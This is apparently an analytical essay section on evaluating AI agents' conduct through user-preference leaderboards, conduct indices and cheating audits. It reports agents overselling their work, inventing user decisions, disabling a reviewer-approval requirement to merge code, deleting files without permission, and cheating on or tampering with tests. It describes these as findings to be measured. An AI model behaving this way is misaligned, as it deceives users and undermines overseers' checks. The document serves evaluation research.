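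The cost depends on the raters. Without ties, it takes about 385 comparisons to estimate the share who prefer the elicited output to within 5 percentage points. Quick judgements cost about a dollar each at the rates Yang and colleagues assumed, so testing one model would cost less than $400. But questions like the café owner's need professionals who check the work properly. At GDPval's estimate of $86 per review, 385 comparisons cost about $33,000, and the extra condition for presentation doubles that. Testing ten models would cost around $660,000, excluding the cost of searching for good prompts. The comparisons should also cover 385 different tasks, because repeated judgements of the same few tasks add much less information.

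Weak elicitation makes the gap look smaller than it is, so a developer that wants a good result has a reason not to try hard. A comparison of models is fair only if evaluators put similar effort into eliciting each one, and a method that suits Claude may not suit GPT. An instruction such as "check whether any runs returned nothing" would make the gap look too large, because it would have revealed the mistake to GPT-6 Astra.

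What counts as ordinary output is also unclear. The same model can behave differently in a company's own app, where a long system prompt shapes its answers, than through the programming interface that other businesses use. Many products also let users choose how long the model reasons. A gap measured at the lowest setting may reflect a user's choice to save time or money, so researchers should report the setting and preferably test more than one.

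Researchers have already run parts of this design. GDPval compared GPT-5 with and without a prompt about inspecting its own documents. This was the right kind of comparison, but it covered only one model and one prompt, which dealt mostly with formatting. Oh and colleagues had GPT-4o revise its own summaries and measured whether the changes matched human priorities, but they did not ask people to compare the two versions. Neither experiment covered advice or factual explanations, where the gap matters most and raters need the most help.

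## Measuring what agents do when users are not watching

A user usually sees only the finished product and the agent's own short summary of its work, not the many steps in between.

Suppose the café owner gives an agent access to her records and asks for a new forecast. The agent returns a tidy spreadsheet and writes that it checked the wages against the payroll files. She likes the spreadsheet and approves it. The agent never opened the payroll files, but she would have to read its log to find out. Comparing the spreadsheet with another agent's wouldn't help, because nothing in it shows that the agent skipped the check.

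Few people could read these logs. In June 2026 Arena described a week of Agent Mode, the part of its site where visitors give agents real tasks. Sessions averaged about 16 tool calls, and more than 3,400 sessions involved very long chains of calls. By the final turn, the model's input in about 32% of recent sessions was at least 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

### How Agent Arena scores a session

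Arena doesn't use pairwise votes for agents. It assigns a model to each session at random and records what happens. The leaderboard it launched in June, Agent Arena, combined five signals:

- **Confirmed success.** Users can click approve or disapprove at every turn, and the last click on a task decides the outcome.
- **Praise or complaint.** A task counts as a success if the user's messages contain more explicit praise than explicit complaint.
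- **Response to correction.** When a user corrects the agent, the outcome is a success if the user accepts the fix, and a failure if they reject it or give up.
- **Error recovery.** When a command fails through the model's own fault, Arena counts how many more commands the agent needs until one works. Giving up brings an extra penalty.
- **Calls to tools that don't exist.** A task counts as a failure if the agent tries to use a tool it has invented.

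Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of jobs and users, so differences in average results come from the models. If users picked their own model, people with the hardest jobs might choose the strongest one and make it look worse than it is.

For each signal, Arena estimates a treatment effect, which it calls net improvement. This is a model's average outcome minus the average outcome under a fixed baseline, normally one in which every model is equally likely. When only the model varies, the effect of model $j$ among $m$ models is

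$$\tau_j = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid j] - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid i],$$

where $Y$ is the outcome of a session. Arena estimates each expected value with a weighted average that gives recent sessions more weight. The headline score in June was the average effect across the five signals.

Suppose three models succeed on 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks. Measured against their average of 60%, their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If a fourth model with a 20% success rate is added, the average falls to 50% and the first three models' effects become +20, +10 and 0, although their success rates haven't changed. Net improvement is therefore relative to the other models on the list, as a Bradley–Terry rating is. In August 2026, with 49 models on the list, Arena (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 a net improvement of 12.19% and GPT-5.6 Sol 10.86%.

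Arena revised the leaderboard in November. It now reports scores in index points and ranks coding, other work, chat and alignment separately. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026) covers 69 models and just over a million sessions, and lists four signals: task completion, praise or complaint, response to correction, and reliability with commands. Claude Fable 5.2 led Claude Opus 5.5 by 107 points overall but by only 4 on task completion, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 beat both. Most of Fable's lead over Opus seems to come from the other three signals.

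### Which signals are preferences

In the June version, three of the five measures (confirmed success, praise and response to correction) record how a user reacted, so they measure preference in a broad sense. The other two, error recovery and calls to nonexistent tools, are checked automatically without relying on anyone's opinion, and they mostly measure competence. None of the five directly measures whether the agent stayed within its permissions or reported its work honestly.

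Signals that depend on users can reward dishonesty. Suppose an agent finishes 70 of 100 tasks and admits that the other 30 are incomplete. If users approve only finished work, its success rate is 70%. A second agent also finishes 70 but falsely claims to have finished 20 of the others. If users believe half of these claims, its success rate is 80%. Arena has seen agents present unfinished work as complete and calls this "bluffing". It reports that bluffing is less common than simply leaving part of a request undone but has worse consequences.

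Random assignment also reduces bias in some signals more than in others. Response to correction can be measured only in sessions where the user corrected something, and error recovery only where a command failed. If a strong model needs correcting only on the hardest jobs, while a weak one needs it on easy jobs too, the strong model could look worse at taking correction than it is.

### Reading the whole session

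Measuring an agent's conduct requires a person or an AI judge to read its logs. In October 2026 Arena introduced its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions. The index covers three failures: acting without authorisation, attributing to users things they never said, and claiming that unfinished work is done. An AI judge applies a written rubric, and people review its work. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers. Newer generations of models did better, but even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

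*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research group Transluce, shows in more detail how this kind of scoring works. The study covers 8,600 sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. It looks for overselling, which means giving the user a better picture of the work than the log supports, and monitor evasion, which means weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission.

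Claude Opus 5 judged the sessions. To check for overselling, it listed the agent's claims, looked for evidence of each one in the log, and decided whether a reasonable user would be misled. A case was severe if it had serious consequences or was blatant. While developing the rubric, the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol argue for the innocent explanation of every case marked as severe, and reviewed the disagreements themselves.

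Of the SWE-chat sessions, 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling. In one session, the agent tried sixteen times to ask the user a question, and a faulty tool returned an empty answer each time. The agent made up a choice each time and saved the results as the user's decisions. In another session, the project required a reviewer's approval before anyone could add code to the main version. The agent turned the requirement off, added its code and turned it back on. It told the user only that it was merging the work.

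These failures fit the definition of a preference gap unusually well. The rubric counts overselling only if the agent could easily have given an accurate report, and any model that can write "all tests pass" can also write "I did not run the tests", so lack of ability is not a plausible explanation. In some sessions, the agent's written reasoning even mentioned the rule it was about to break or the test it had just removed, which is good evidence that it could tell what the user wanted. It would be much harder to establish that a model that answered a medical question wrongly could have done better and could tell what the user wanted.

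The rates are less reliable. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion, possibly because that person's projects had detailed review rules for an agent to break. Without that user, the 1.9% rate might be closer to 1%. Many other sessions had no checks to evade, so the rate among sessions with a check must be higher than 1.9%. The judge also had trouble catching agents that misled users by leaving something out.

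Zhang warns against comparing models using these data, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. A model that programmers choose for releasing software has more chances to do serious damage than one they use for small edits. Assigning models at random, as Arena does in Agent Mode, avoids this problem.

Collections of incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, because they don't count the sessions in which nothing went wrong. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 unverified reports from users. About 17% of these concern destructive actions, and only 1.2% concern tampering with tests. This difference may reflect what users notice as much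 as what agents do, since a missing folder is easier to notice than an altered test.

### Why Grok 4.7 scores well on one measure and badly on another

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results that seem to contradict Arena's. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 private scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 50.9% for Grok 4.7, the second worst of 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Opus 5.5, which also did well on Arena's index, cheated in 4.1%.

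The 50-point gap between Grok and GPT-6.2 Astra is too large to be due to chance, even though the estimates are rough. Gray Swan ran each scenario variant five times, and the interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the small number of scenarios makes 50.9% harder to interpret. A model that always cheated in half the scenarios and never in the rest would score about the same as one that cheated half the time in all of them.

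Gray Swan's definition of cheating only partly overlaps with Arena's three failures. It covers tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. Arena would presumably count that as an unauthorised action. An agent that rigged a test and openly said so would be cheating by Gray Swan's definition but might commit none of Arena's three failures, while an agent that invented a user's instructions could do badly on Arena's index without meeting Gray Swan's definition.

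The tasks differ too. Gray Swan designs scenarios to find out whether agents cheat, while Arena takes whatever jobs people bring, and many of those may offer no tempting shortcut. This explains why an agent could cheat in half of Gray Swan's runs and only rarely in real use. It doesn't explain by itself why Grok would rank near the top on Arena, because a model that cheats more when it can should still cheat more overall. For the ranking to change, other failures have to outweigh cheating. Take two invented models:

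| | Model S | Model T |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats when a shortcut is available | 50% | 1% |
| Sessions that offer a shortcut | 2% | 2% |
| Sessions with cheating | 1% | 0.02% |
| Sessions with another failure | 4% | 6% |
| Sessions with any failure | 5% | about 6% |

Model S would do much worse in Gray Swan's test and slightly better on an index of all failures in ordinary use, and both results would be correct.

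The judges may also miss different things. In a designed scenario, the evaluator knows in advance where the shortcut is and what the agent should have done. A judge reading a real session often can't tell how much a skipped test mattered. If Grok's failures are hard to see in a log, Arena's judge would overrate it. The systems tested may also differ even when they have the same name, because an agent's instructions, tools and reasoning time can vary between the two tests.

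So the two results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general claim that Grok 4.7 is well or badly aligned. Arena and Gray Swan could exchange logs to find out why their results differ. If Arena's judge also gave Grok low marks on Gray Swan's runs, the difference would come mainly from the tasks. If it gave high marks, the difference would come from the definitions or the judges.

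### How much a cheating rate depends on the test

Other audits disagree just as widely, even on a single benchmark. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, compares three audits of Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges:

| Audit | Cheating found |
|---|---|
| NIST | 0.3% of logs |
| Meerkat | 3.4% of successful runs |
| Kouremetis | 37.1% of successful runs |

The audits covered different models, and the first counted all logs while the others counted only successes. The reported rates also depend on what each audit could detect. NIST, the US standards agency, cautions that its cheating figures reflect what its tool found and are not an absolute claim about any model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its rates as lower bounds because its AI monitor may miss cases.

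Instructions also change how often models cheat. Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks. With no instruction against cheating, they cheated in 33% of runs. Under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, they cheated in 8.5%. The prompt elicited rule-following that the models were capable of but often didn't show by default, so much of the cheating is part of the preference gap. However, four models cheated more under a prompt meant to stop them, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure.

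How often agents cheat also depends on the other agents around them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A rate measured on agents working alone could therefore greatly underestimate how often the same model cheats in a team.

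### Whether users approve of agents that behave well

If users' reactions tracked good conduct, nobody would need a separate index. One rough check is to put Arena's coding scores, which rest largely on users' reactions, beside the cheating rates from Gray Swan's tracker:

| Model | Arena's coding score | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,487 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,380 | 4.1% |
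| Gemini 4 Neon | 1,327 | 8.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,313 | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1,258 | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 1,229 | 18.6% |

The rank correlation between a high coding score and a low cheating rate is about 0.1, close to zero. But six models are far too few to support a conclusion, and all six are strong, which weakens the correlation by narrowing the range of ability. Even with 60 models, the comparison would mix conduct with ability, because users like agents that finish the job.

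ShellBench, a benchmark of 100 simulated workplace tasks, shows that AI agents can get the right result while breaking safety rules. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reports 2,589 safety failures among 26,151 runs that were otherwise correct, or about one in ten. A user who checked only the result would probably have approved of most of these. To tell whether success and good conduct go together, we would also need the rate of safety failures among the runs that got the task wrong.

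A better test would look at single sessions. Write

$$\Delta = P(\text{approval} \mid \text{misconduct}) - P(\text{approval} \mid \text{no misconduct}).$$

If $\Delta$ is well below zero, users withhold approval when an agent misbehaves. If it is near zero, they either don't notice or don't mind. The comparison should stay within one model and one kind of task, because hard tasks can cause both misconduct and disapproval. It should also treat each kind of failure separately, because users may well notice a deleted file, while a false claim to have run a check is meant to go unnoticed.

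Arena is well placed to run this test because it both collects approvals and judges conduct. Suppose 2% of its 90,000 sessions contained a given failure and a tenth of those users clicked approve or disapprove. That would leave 180 sessions, enough to estimate the approval rate after misconduct to within about 7 percentage points. Arena could then show those users the relevant part of the log and ask again whether they approve, to distinguish users who missed the failure from users who didn't mind it.

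### Whose standard an index of conduct applies

One possible objection is that a conduct index doesn't measure human preferences. Arena and Transluce decide what counts as misconduct and an AI judge applies their rubric, so the user's opinion isn't counted. The index may measure only how well a model matches the evaluator's idea of a good agent.

The objection is persuasive when it comes to permissions. Under Transluce's rubric, an unauthorised bypass counts as monitor evasion even if the agent disclosed it, the change was small and the check was raising false alarms. In one session, an agent repeatedly overrode the rules protecting a project's main code, and the user simply asked for more changes. Zhang acknowledges that some users may have found this convenient. For those users, the rubric recorded a failure when the agent did what they wanted. A developer who trained a model against such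 a rubric might end up with an agent that asks permission so often that people stop using it.

This objection is much weaker for false reports. Hardly anyone wants an agent to claim that a test passed when it never ran, so the rubric can stand in for the user's preference, as automatic tests did in the Codex experiment. If an index reported false claims separately from unauthorised actions, readers could give more weight to the score for false claims, which depends less on the evaluator's judgement.

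*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours and validated its AI scoring against human judges. This kind of agreement shows that people and the AI judge score the behaviour similarly, but not that users would have chosen the same list of behaviours. The paper also found a general factor that explained much of the difference between models across behaviours, whereas Jagadeesh and colleagues found only weak correlations between alignment tests on OpenAI's models. If the general factor is real, an overall score depends less on which behaviours an evaluator includes. But a judge biased towards a model's manner could raise that model's scores on every behaviour and produce the same pattern.

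For some requests, an evaluator has to overrule the user. On 3 December 2026, Arena published a separate safety ranking based on 735 requests for help with acts such as cyberattacks and fraud. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, 15 open-weight models complied in about 15% of runs. The requesters presumably wanted the agent to comply, so a preference score would have rewarded the wrong behaviour. The final message could also mislead, because in 29.5% of cases the agent refused only after taking some action.

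For ordinary work, evaluators could give much of the decision back to users by asking them before a session what the agent may do without permission. One person might allow it to delete temporary files, while another might want to approve every change. The judge would then score the agent against that user's limits. Users can't foresee every situation, so evaluators would still need a general rubric for the rest, but fewer scores would depend on the evaluators' taste.
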